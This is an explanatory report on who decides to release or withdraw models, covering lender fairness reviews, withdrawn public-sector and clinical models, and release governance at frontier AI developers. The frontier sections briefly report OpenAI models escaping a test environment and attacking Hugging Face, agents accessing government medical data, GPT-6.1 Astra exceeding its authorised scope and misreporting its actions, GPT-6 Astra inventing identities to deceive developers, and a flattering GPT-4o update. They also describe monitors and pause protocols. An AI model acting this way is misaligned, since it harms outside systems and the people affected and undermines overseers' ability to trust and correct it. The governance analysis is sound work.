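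The researchers approached more than 100 people to recruit those 35, who came from dozens of organisations and spoke on condition of anonymity for themselves and their employers. Earlier studies of fairness work had mostly reached engineers, because compliance staff seldom talk to outsiders. This study also included lawyers and regulators, but nobody from a small lender or a state regulator. Some participants may also have described their own programmes too favourably.

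### How American lenders test a model

Everyone who worked for a lender covered by fair-lending law described a unit responsible for complying with it. Many said the lender first rates each new model by risk. Models that affect consumers more directly get higher ratings, so the lender looks most closely at models that approve or price loans.

Staff then check each of the model's inputs for disparate treatment, deciding on the basis of race, sex or another protected characteristic. Some lenders keep green, yellow and red lists. Green inputs have a clear and defensible connection with credit, yellow ones need more analysis, and modellers may not use red ones. Staff also test statistically whether an input that looks harmless is so closely correlated with race that it acts as a proxy.

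Lenders also test the riskiest models for disparate impact, in which a practice that looks neutral leaves one group worse off without a sufficient business reason. Besides the disparity ratio, they use the standardised mean difference, the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of the scores. If the scores in the running example follow bell curves of the same width, approval rates of 50% and 42% correspond to a standardised difference of 0.2. A stricter cut-off can lower the disparity ratio but doesn't change the standardised difference, so a lender that watched only the latter would miss the fall.

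A lawyer described a different test, in which an institution compares the model's predictions with each group's past default rates and considers the risk low if the model wouldn't widen the difference between groups. The lender's credit model could pass this test without narrowing its gap. In the example, 50% of applicants in the larger group and 40% in the smaller one would repay, so a model that predicted exactly those rates would look justified. The test can't show whether worse loan terms caused the past default rates, or whether another model would predict as well with a smaller gap.

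One lawyer's firm often skipped statistical testing for models built on ordinary credit data, partly because it wasn't sure what it would change if it found a disparity. An engineer said that lenders mostly tested for race and sex because regulators seemed satisfied with that, although the law also covers characteristics such as age and religion.

### The search for a fairer model

When a test shows a disparity, many lenders look for a "less discriminatory algorithm", a model that performs about as well with a smaller gap. The most common method is to remove one input, retrain the model, and check whether the gap shrinks, then put the input back and try the next. Several participants thought this method no longer works for complex models. Suppose a model uses the length of an applicant's credit history, the number of accounts and the age of the oldest card. If developers remove one of these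 inputs, the model can recover much of the same information from the other two, so the gap hardly changes.

A few lenders search much more widely, training thousands of candidate models with different inputs and settings and picking the fairest of those that perform within 1% or 2% of the best. One engineer's legal department accepted this because the developers used data on race only to compare finished models, never as an input. Another engineer's team trained models against a second network designed to detect bias, much as the AT&T researchers did, and found this far more effective than removing inputs.

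The main source of conflict was how much accuracy to give up, and firms rarely had a fixed rule. Some accepted no loss. One outside specialist had worked with modellers who treated a change of 0.000001 in a model's AUC as meaningful. The AUC is the chance that a borrower who repays gets a higher score than one who defaults. With 1,000 borrowers of each kind there are a million pairs, so a change that small means the model ranks one pair differently, which no lender could notice.

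In another of their examples, which is harder to dismiss, some modellers with a model that scored 0.50 on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic would reject an alternative that scored 0.49. The KS statistic is the largest gap, across all cut-offs, between the share of good borrowers above the cut-off and the share of bad borrowers above it. A model that approves 75% of good borrowers and 25% of bad ones at that cut-off scores 0.50, and one that approves 74.5% and 25.5% scores 0.49. Among 1,000 of each, the second model refuses five more good borrowers and accepts five more bad ones. If a refused good borrower costs the lender $900 and an accepted bad one $4,100, as in the earlier cut-off calculation, the second model loses an extra $25,000 for every 2,000 applicants, and the lender in the running example sees more than 2,000 a week.

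So a small loss of accuracy can be expensive if it is real. In a test on 1,000 borrowers of each kind, chance would typically move either model's KS score by about 0.02, twice the disputed difference. Comparing both models on the same borrowers reduces the uncertainty, but someone with statistical training still has to check whether the difference is larger than chance would explain before an executive spends money to avoid the loss.

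Two participants also thought lenders were inconsistent. One asked why a lender that lets a model get 2.5% or 5% worse through drift before retraining it won't accept the same loss to reduce a disparity. The cases differ somewhat, because the loss from drift lasts only until the next retraining, while the loss from a fairer model would last as long as the lender used the model. But a lender that tolerates a 5% loss for months can hardly argue that a 1% loss makes a model unusable.

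### Advice that executives can reject

An engineer said that the fair-lending team acts as a legal adviser, and that company policy allows an executive to decide that a fairer model isn't worth its cost. The executive then accepts the legal risk of using the original model. Six other participants described a similar arrangement. A lawyer doubted that anyone expected a lender to make unprofitable decisions to reduce a disparity.

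The law gives executives some room to keep a practice that produces gaps between groups. Under the disparate-impact doctrine, a lender only has to show that the practice meets a legitimate business need. Some lenders met that test by pointing to projected losses or by arguing that everyone in the industry did the same.

Suppose a fairer model would cost the lender $150,000 a year in extra defaults, and a discrimination case over the current model would cost $5 million. An executive who considers only the lender's money will switch to the fairer model only if she thinks the chance of such a case is above 3% a year. At 5%, for example, the expected cost of a case is $250,000 a year, which is more than the cost of the extra defaults. The applicants' losses affect her choice only through the lender's legal risk.

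Fair-lending staff who can't block a model have to rely on persuasion. One lawyer asked colleagues whether they would want their grandmothers to know what the firm was doing. An outside specialist called the arguments over acceptable losses "the source of half of my misery in life".

The separation between modellers and fairness testers makes persuasion harder, because the people who could build a fairer model often don't know what is wrong with the current one. One engineer gave this as part of the reason for leaving a job. Some lenders have begun to relax the separation. At one, modellers can run an automatic bias estimator during development, but only a limited number of times. The lawyer who described this arrangement said that with 150 runs, modellers could work out the demographic data the firm wanted to keep from them. At other lenders, a single team first builds the most accurate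 model, then formally closes that stage and tests for disparities.

When a lender wants to launch a model despite a disparity, staff often write a memo for the regulator. It describes the model, lists its inputs, gives the test results, and explains why the lender did or didn't adopt any fairer alternative. This is close to the signed approval record that a release gate needs. But one engineer, who had also worked as a regulator, said that many lenders mainly wanted to look as if they had searched for a fairer alternative. If a memo was written to defend a decision already made, it is poor evidence that anyone considered changing that decision.

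### Examiners as the main motive

One participant, a lawyer, said their firm wouldn't review its models for fairness if there were no legal risk, and that it worried more about examinations than lawsuits. Bank examiners visit regularly and can ask to see a lender's tests even if no one has complained. In employment, by contrast, the federal agency mostly waits for a worker to complain, and someone rejected by a model seldom knows enough to do so.

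Examinations therefore gave fair-lending staff much of their influence. Staff could tell an executive that an examiner would ask about the gap, or point to a competitor's recent settlement. But examiners' priorities can change with the government. Black and colleagues note that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer credit, largely ended its reviews for disparate impact with a memo that ruled out bias assessments based solely on statistical evidence.

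The regulation formally changed after the interviews. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on 22 April that took effect on 21 July, provides that the main federal law against credit discrimination "does not authorize disparate-impact liability". The bureau received about 64,500 comments on its proposal and adopted it without substantial change. The Trump administration had already taken other steps to curb fair-lending supervision and enforcement, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*.

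The CFPB argues from the wording of the Act, which prohibits discrimination but lacks the language about effects found in some other civil-rights laws. The 1977 regulation that recognised disparate impact relied instead on congressional committee reports, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether the Act covers it. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, disagrees with the CFPB. Its *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* cites fifty years of consistent interpretation by regulators and courts, during which Congress amended the Act several times without removing disparate impact. Black and colleagues also observe that courts have consistently found that the Act covers disparate impact, and add that a regulator's rule doesn't settle what the Act means.

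A fair-housing group sued in Washington to challenge the rule before it took effect. On 29 October the National Urban League and an association of community developers filed a second suit in Massachusetts. Rouzer (2026) reports that suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, written for the NCLC, which represents both plaintiffs.

Intentional discrimination remains illegal under the rule, including the deliberate use of a neutral-looking input as a proxy for race. Borrowers can still bring disparate-impact claims over mortgages under the Fair Housing Act, and over other loans under some states' laws. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders of this in writing. A lender that makes unsecured personal loans in a state without such a law now faces much less legal risk from an unintended disparity between groups.

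In the example above, the executive might lower the estimated chance of a case from 5% to 1%, and the fairer model would lose its financial justification even though neither model had changed. The interviews took place before the rule, so they can't show how many lenders have reacted this way. But if participants described their firms' motives correctly, an adviser whose influence depended on examiners has lost much of it. If the lender's own policy requires a validator's signature, the validator could still block a release until someone changed the policy.

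### Managers who depend on developers

In Dutch public bodies, the business side has less control over such choices than at American lenders. The Dutch have good reason to care who makes them, because their government resigned in 2021 after the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of abusing childcare benefits. For *Analysing and Organising Human Communications for AI Fairness-Related Decisions*, Dankloff, Skoric and colleagues (2024) interviewed five managers, three developers and three advisers who worked on algorithms for the Dutch public sector. Ten of the 11 worked in social security.

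The managers supervised the developers' technical decisions but often relied on the developers' judgement about bias. One manager with no technical background said that technical colleagues advised on when a model was good enough, and called this "a bit of a grey area". Another had technical training but still sometimes found bias analysis too complex to understand. In the terms used earlier, the managers had formal authority, but developers had much of the real authority.

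The developers made some decisions that sounded technical but affected public policy. In one case, a developer and a municipality chose a model's performance measures together, but two people on the development team made the final selection. In fraud detection, such a choice can determine whether the model flags more innocent people or misses more fraud. An expert in social benefits could say which mistake does more harm, but Dankloff and colleagues found that such experts were often missing when developers needed them.

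It was also not always clear who made the final decision to develop or use a system. Managers were the main people deciding whom else to involve, but the study doesn't show that they generally decided on release. Oversight after release appears to have been weaker still. Participants mentioned model evaluation 90 times and monitoring ten times, and one developer said that the team didn't monitor what municipalities did with the results. The developer's remark is more direct evidence than the counts, which measure what people talked about rather than who held power, and people asked how they built a system will talk more about building it. If the people who understand a model stop monitoring it once it is live, the managers who remain may be unable to recognise a reason to withdraw it.

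In their small study of AI projects, Suksakul and colleagues found that people negotiated authority case by case. The diaries they collected describe a software company whose first customer-support chatbot drew its answers from manuals in two languages, but the answers often differed from how support staff solved problems. The team then rebuilt the system around procedures that people had written and gave support staff a web tool for updating topics and recording questions the chatbot had failed to answer. Because support staff knew the work, they gained control over part of the system that their rank would not have given them.

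That flexibility helped the company fix a poor prototype whose worst result was bad advice about software. It would be riskier at the lender. If the head of lending and the validator negotiated every disputed release from scratch, the more persuasive one would tend to win, and a rejected applicant's lawyer might later find that each thought the other had decided. The diaries are also one-sided evidence on this point, since two engineers who built the chatbot wrote both.

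### Three models that organisations withdrew

Cases of withdrawal show whether anyone used the powers that people describe in interviews. Two well-known cases come from a city and a hospital, and the GPT-4o update is a useful comparison.

| | Smart Check, Amsterdam | Sepsis model, University of Michigan | GPT-4o update, OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the alarm | The city's own results from a live pilot | Nurses | Staff watching usage and users' feedback |
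| Who decided | The city | The hospital's committee for clinical AI | OpenAI, which named no individual |
| When | After the pilot | Three to four weeks after the first COVID-19 patient | Four days after the rollout began |
| Fallback | Existing ways of choosing cases to investigate | Doctors' and nurses' own judgement | The previous version, which also flattered users |

**Amsterdam.** From 2021 Amsterdam tried to build a fair model, Smart Check, for detecting welfare fraud. It used 15 pieces of data to pick out social assistance applications that might need investigation. An employee then checked each one, according to the city's entry in the Dutch government's register of algorithms. The city had examined the model for bias by characteristics such as age, country of birth and nationality.

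When those tests showed bias, the city revised the model before using it on live applications. But some biases remained in the pilot, including one against women, and the city scrapped the system, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's summary of an investigation by three news organisations. One of them, MIT Technology Review, reports that the city found the system neither fair nor effective. In response to a public records request, the city later gave the journalists several versions of the model and data on how it had treated real applicants.

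The employee who checked each flagged application could not have solved this problem. If the model flagged too many women, more women would face an investigation even if the employee cleared every one of them.

Amsterdam also made the decision easier by running Smart Check as a pilot and committing in the register to deciding at the end whether the new way of working was better for citizens. Continuing therefore required a positive decision, as a release does, and nobody had to justify disrupting a process that staff already relied on. The decision was also easier because the model was ineffective, so the city didn't have to choose between a fair system and one that caught more fraud. The case doesn't show what the city would have done with an unfair model that worked well.

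The University of Michigan's hospital used a model from Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, to warn staff about patients who might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When COVID-19 patients began to arrive in 2020, alerts rose even though the hospital had fewer patients than usual. Nurses reported alert levels that "felt untenable", according to Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. In April the hospital's governing committee for clinical AI switched the model off, according to DHInsights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts*.

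The cause was probably a form of concept drift. The model had learned to associate fever with bacterial sepsis, and suddenly many patients had a fever because of a virus. The nurses didn't need to know the cause to report that alerts were taking up time they needed for patients, and a body with the authority to stop the model acted on their reports within weeks.

The hospital was slower to learn how well the model had worked before the pandemic. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* describes a study of about 38,500 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019, published after the committee had acted. At the alert threshold the hospital had chosen from Epic's suggested range, the model identified 33% of the 2,552 patients who developed sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition. That is about 840 patients correctly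 flagged, 1,700 missed and 6,100 flagged who did not have sepsis.

The pandemic caused neither problem. In the study, the model's AUC, a measure of overall accuracy, was 0.63, whereas Epic and its research partners reported 0.76 to 0.83. A validator could have found this gap by testing the model on the hospital's own patients before anyone relied on it. Nurses' reports were a much better warning of excessive alerts than of missed patients, because a missed patient produces no alert for them to notice.

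The study also gives a rough idea of what patients lost when the committee switched the model off. Over ten months, the model had flagged about 180 sepsis patients whom clinicians had missed, or 7% of all sepsis patients. The committee couldn't have known this result in April 2020, but it could reasonably expect staff to keep looking for sepsis without the model. The choice would have been harder at a hospital where staff had stopped looking for sepsis themselves.

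*Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, recommends that hospitals set up such a committee, with members who understand both the AI system and how clinicians will use it. Co-author Karandeep Singh also helped to study the Michigan alerts. The advice fits the case, though one quick decision can't show that committees are usually quick. The Michigan committee acted when there were so many alerts that the problem was obvious to everyone on the wards. A gap of 16 loan approvals a week would not prompt a committee to act in the same way.

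### Models that nobody withdrew

In all three cases someone stopped the model, which is largely why the cases are known. Organisations that find a fault and keep the model running seldom announce it. Suppose 1,000 organisations discover that a live model is unfair, and 100 withdraw it. If 10% of the withdrawals become public, but only 1% of the decisions to keep the model running, outsiders will read about ten withdrawals and nine decisions to keep going. They might conclude that about half of organisations withdraw a model they find to be unfair, when only one in ten did.

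The published cases are also unusual in how easily the public could learn about them. Amsterdam had to answer a public records request, and the University of Michigan employs researchers who publish papers about its models. Anyone who used ChatGPT could see the fault in OpenAI's model. A private lender has no duty to release its models to journalists, and a refused applicant can't see how the model treated others. A lender can also replace an unfair model at the next scheduled update without giving the reason, so outsiders may not recognize the change as a withdrawal.

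The fair-lending interviews come closest to filling this gap, because participants described executives who knew about a disparity and were free to launch the model anyway. But they didn't say how often executives did so. The best records are probably the memos lenders write to justify such launches and examiners' responses to them. Researchers can't count how many of those cases ended with a different model, because supervision is confidential, partly so that lenders will speak frankly to examiners.

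## Who decides on release at frontier AI developers

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, publish more about how they decide on release than lenders do. A refused loan applicant usually can't find out who approved the lender's model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the developers' safety policies and lists accountability as a common feature, meaning that the companies intend to have internal and external oversight.

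These policies deal mainly with catastrophes, not unfairness. The best documented is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers "severe harm", meaning a disaster that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. A chatbot that gave one group of users worse advice than another would fall outside the framework, as did the update that made GPT-4o more flattering.

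### OpenAI's chain of approval

Under the framework, a new frontier model goes through five steps before release:

1. Staff test what the model can do in biology and chemistry, hacking, and improving AI itself. They summarise the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. If the model reaches a "High" or "Critical" level in any of these, staff write a Safeguards Report on the planned protections, how well they work and what risk remains. A Critical model could create a kind of threat without precedent.
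3. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, reviews the reports. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or recommend stronger safeguards or a more limited release.
4. OpenAI's leadership, defined as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk.
5. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and, where necessary, the board can reverse it.

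The advisory group has expertise but little power of its own. Leadership appoints the members, who serve one-year terms, and the chair, who settles any decision the group has to make. Leadership can also decide without the group, which has no ability to "filibuster" under the framework. At the lender, by contrast, a release needs the validator's signature.

The group may still have a good deal of real authority, because a chief executive can't study every test. Employees can also ask for a summary of the results and the group's recommendation, within limits for sensitive information, so an executive who overruled the group would have trouble hiding it from the staff.

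The framework gives less detail about withdrawing a model. If OpenAI finds that its safeguards aren't working as expected, it will check the evidence and review the safeguards. In an emergency the group's chair coordinates an immediate response with leadership, but under the decision-making rules the chair can't order a rollback alone. In the 2025 version, OpenAI gave safety drills a lower priority, in favour of continual testing by simulated attackers. Such tests can find weak safeguards but don't show whether an order to stop a model would work.

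### The board committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee gained a stronger position in October 2025, when OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The committee remained part of OpenAI's nonprofit parent. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change on conditions described in a review by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring. Under these conditions, directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide on safety and security, and the committee can require safeguards or halt a release.

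The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in a lawsuit that it had twice formally asked for models to be delayed and had met no pushback. He also testified that its requests for more information had delayed models on many other occasions. OpenAI has not said when or why the committee made the two formal requests.

Kolter is a professor of machine learning and sits only on the nonprofit's board, so he has technical expertise and some distance from the business. The other directors serve on both boards. OpenAI had agreed to appoint a second nonprofit-only director within a year of the restructuring but had not done so by September 2026. Not For Private Gain also found no public evidence that the committee, whose members work part-time, had its own staff. Without staff, the committee would depend on the company to tell it about possible problems.

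### What changed in May and August 2026

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it complies with California law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The document leaves the chain of approval unchanged and refers readers to the 2025 framework for details. The board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary now oversees risks for EU purposes. The new framework also covers smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident.

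OpenAI (2026) presents the older framework as the foundation of its approach, while Not For Private Gain calls the newer framework "watered-down". The newer framework omits both the promise to stop development when a model reaches the Critical level and the advisory group's responsibility for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. These omissions matter because California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the newer framework.

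The question of who could stop a model before release arose that summer, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". The tests continued by default, and on 4 July the models crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later, and the models then attacked Hugging Face.

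OpenAI changed that default in August. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), an automatic monitor now alerts the safety, security and research teams when a model probably breaks a critical security boundary. If they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Work on Toyota's assembly line likewise stops unless someone resolves the problem in time. By OpenAI's account, people still have to order the pause, though eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes it as immediate.

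The research team has a reason to keep its own work running, so it helps that two other teams receive the alert. Once someone gives the order to stop, OpenAI can halt the output of research runs within 35 seconds, according to 日本時事新聞's Japanese-language report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

These precautions take time and computing power. OpenAI paused one kind of training on models meant for release for two weeks, kept its largest planned run on hold, and estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the activity being monitored. A safety specialist could recommend all this, but someone with authority over the company's budget and schedule had to accept it. The August announcement did not change who approves a release.

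### Rules written after the results

OpenAI's 2025 framework was meant to ensure that safeguards were ready before any model reached the Critical level. OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified them. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model's hacking ability had reached Critical, the first model it had given that rating. It had not yet updated the framework.

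In August OpenAI reported that it couldn't rule out the Critical level, and it tightened security. But as Not For Private Gain points out, the company was devising the safeguards when it already needed them. Its leadership therefore had to judge, without a standard written beforehand, whether the safeguards were sufficient. The lender avoids this problem because its head of lending sets the fairness limit in advance.

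The Financial Times and OpenAI also give conflicting accounts of who now prepares the evidence. The Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI says its research leaders for hacking, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

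Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams now handle the separate risks. Constantin worries that no single team has the whole picture. One specialist may notice that a model is good at hacking and another that it hides its actions, but the combination is more dangerous than either alone. Jain could bring the findings together, so splitting the work doesn't prove that oversight got worse, but it does make the release decision depend more on her.

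### The cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

Kanchwala reports that OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal revealed that the company had cancelled the release. The model's test results had worsened for keeping to its authorised scope and for reporting its own actions. A model with both faults might exceed its instructions and then give the user a misleading account of what it did.

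Cancelling was awkward for OpenAI. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the news came a day before DevDay, the company's event for developers, and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. OpenAI intended to keep using the same base model for later versions while it worked on the faults, so cancelling the launch did not mean abandoning the underlying research.

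Jain explained the test results publicly, but OpenAI has not disclosed who made the decision. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* attributes it to the company. There are at least three possibilities:

- The Safety Advisory Group recommended against release and the chief executive agreed. Then the formal chain worked, and an adviser without a veto was persuasive enough.
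- Jain or the product team withdrew the model before it reached the chief executive. In that case real authority lay lower down than the framework suggests.
- The board committee asked for a delay. Then the check from outside management was decisive.

The first possibility fits the framework, because a model with High or Critical abilities may also need a report on safeguards against its own misbehaviour. But without more information, the case is evidence only that OpenAI can cancel a launch over test results, so another organisation can't use it to choose which of these arrangements to copy.

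### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft

The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which the company has since revised, gives the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer the final decision about a model that may have reached a dangerous level of ability. Before going ahead, they must share the decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but they don't need the agreement of either. The trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, can appoint a majority of the board.

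The officer's job resembles the lead validator's, except that the officer may also have a large stake in the business. In 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. He was highly qualified to question the evidence, but as a co-founder he also stood to gain from a successful launch.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company was delaying its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

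A safety researcher can explain why a six-week training delay would help, but leaving the computers idle and answering to investors for the lost time requires a chief executive's business authority. The chief executive could also shorten the delay if a competitor moved ahead. The effect on risk may be small. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay, which limits its effect.

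Google DeepMind gives the decision to committees. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), a model that reaches a critical capability level can be generally released only after an appropriate corporate governance body finds the case for its safety adequate. The framework mentions several internal councils that could do this, including one on the safety of advanced AI. A council can combine more kinds of expertise than one executive, but outsiders can't tell from this arrangement which person would be accountable for a bad release.

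Under Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), the executive officers responsible for the company's AI governance programme, or their delegates, make the final decision on release. Staff first recommend the release and make the case that the remaining risk is acceptable and that the benefits outweigh it. Delegation is practical for a company with many models, but the person who signs may rank far below the person with real power over the business.

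| Developer | Who decides | Expertise | Commercial interest | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Chief executive or a designated person | Mostly from the advisory group | Strong, since the decider runs or works for the business | Board committee can halt a release |
| Anthropic (2024 policy) | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The first-named officers were both AI researchers | Strong for both | Board and trust learn of the decision first |
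| Google DeepMind | An internal governance body | Can include several fields | Members belong to the company, but no one person owns the launch | Councils separate from the model's developers |
| Microsoft | Executives for AI governance, or delegates | No set technical qualification | Less direct if they don't run the product | Review by executives outside the development team |

At all four companies, people inside the firm make the final decision. None of the companies copies the EU's rule for medicines, under which an executive focused on sales can't release a batch without a scientist's certificate. OpenAI's board committee comes closest to having an independent veto, but it works part-time and relies on the information the company sends it.

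### Should a company decide alone?

Jackson thinks cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra was probably right but objects to OpenAI making the decision. A company has a financial reason to offer the best model on the market, and its rivals may not be as careful. Jackson also argues that OpenAI has not earned blind trust, because it has repeatedly failed to contain its models and once took weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data.

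Competition makes the objection stronger, because it takes only one careless company to release a dangerous model. Suppose five developers each have a model that is too dangerous to release, and each has a 5% chance of releasing it by mistake. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one model is released is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. If an outside assessor must also approve each release and catches 70% of the mistakes, each company's chance drops to 1.5% and the overall chance to about 7%. These figures are only illustrative, because pressure to keep up with a rival would make the mistakes more likely to happen together, and the assessor's errors might be linked too.

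OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its safety requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions limit how far competition can weaken safeguards, but OpenAI judges whether it has met them.

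A reader who commented on Jackson's article replied that only the company that created a model can decide not to release it. This is a fair point about refusals, since nobody proposes forcing OpenAI to launch a model it considers unsafe, and a government veto would not have changed the Astra decision. Jackson's objection is much stronger against a company's right to release a model, because the people who might be harmed have no vote.

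Outside testing is feasible, though some argue that outsiders know too little, since they may depend on the developer for access and their tests can miss what the model's builders have seen. Jackson cites a report by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, which found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. For example, it invented identities to deceive developers. The institute published this finding after the model's release, too late to prevent the launch, but it could still inform a withdrawal.

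Governments also have their own interests. A government that buys AI for its army may be lenient towards a supplier, and one that dislikes a company may be harsh. An official who is blamed for every harmful release but never for a delay will tend to refuse, like the lender's risk officer. Requiring written reasons and allowing appeals would address these problems better than leaving the decision with the seller.

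OpenAI wants Congress to adopt mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do, and it backs California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors. A company can support such rules and still keep the final decision on release, because an auditor can report that the company broke its own procedure without having any power to block the model.

The best way to divide authority between a developer and outsiders depends on the decision. An outside veto over a release delays the model but can prevent harm. Mistakes are especially serious when the developer publishes the weights, because it can't recall them. The company has to be able to carry out an emergency shutdown by itself, since it controls the computers and may have only minutes.

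### What the rules require

American companies have voluntarily accepted some outside checks. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Microsoft is not among them. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. How useful the audits are will depend on those standards and on whether auditors can see the evidence before a release or only afterwards.

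State laws are binding but mainly require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers their internal governance practices and to report critical incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers, which helps when an executive overrides an adviser's objection. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), a summary by The Paypers, describes similar duties from January 2027 for developers with revenue above $500 million, with 72 hours to report an incident and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

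Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An annual audit can show whether a company followed its chain of approval, but it comes too late to stop a particular launch. A developer that releases a model every two months would make six release decisions between audits.

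The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) has the most detailed rules on who should be responsible. It is voluntary, but following it is a recognised way to show compliance with the EU AI Act. A company can satisfy its section on responsibility by dividing the work as follows:

- A board committee or another independent body oversees how the company manages risk.
- Executives who run activities such as research or product development own the risks these create.
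- At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors the work. This person must not also run research or product development.
- Internal auditors, or outside ones where appropriate, check whether the process is adequate.

This is close to the division suggested for the lender. The executive who profits from a release is responsible for its risks, and someone who doesn't profit from it monitors the process. But the code doesn't give the monitoring executive a veto, so the lender's validator would have more power over a release.

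Under the code, independent outside evaluators are also expected to test a model, unless that model is about as safe as one already assessed or the company can't find qualified evaluators. In its public summary of how it follows the code, OpenAI says only that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts". A company that follows the code in full can still receive a worrying outside report, record why it considers the risk acceptable, and release the model.
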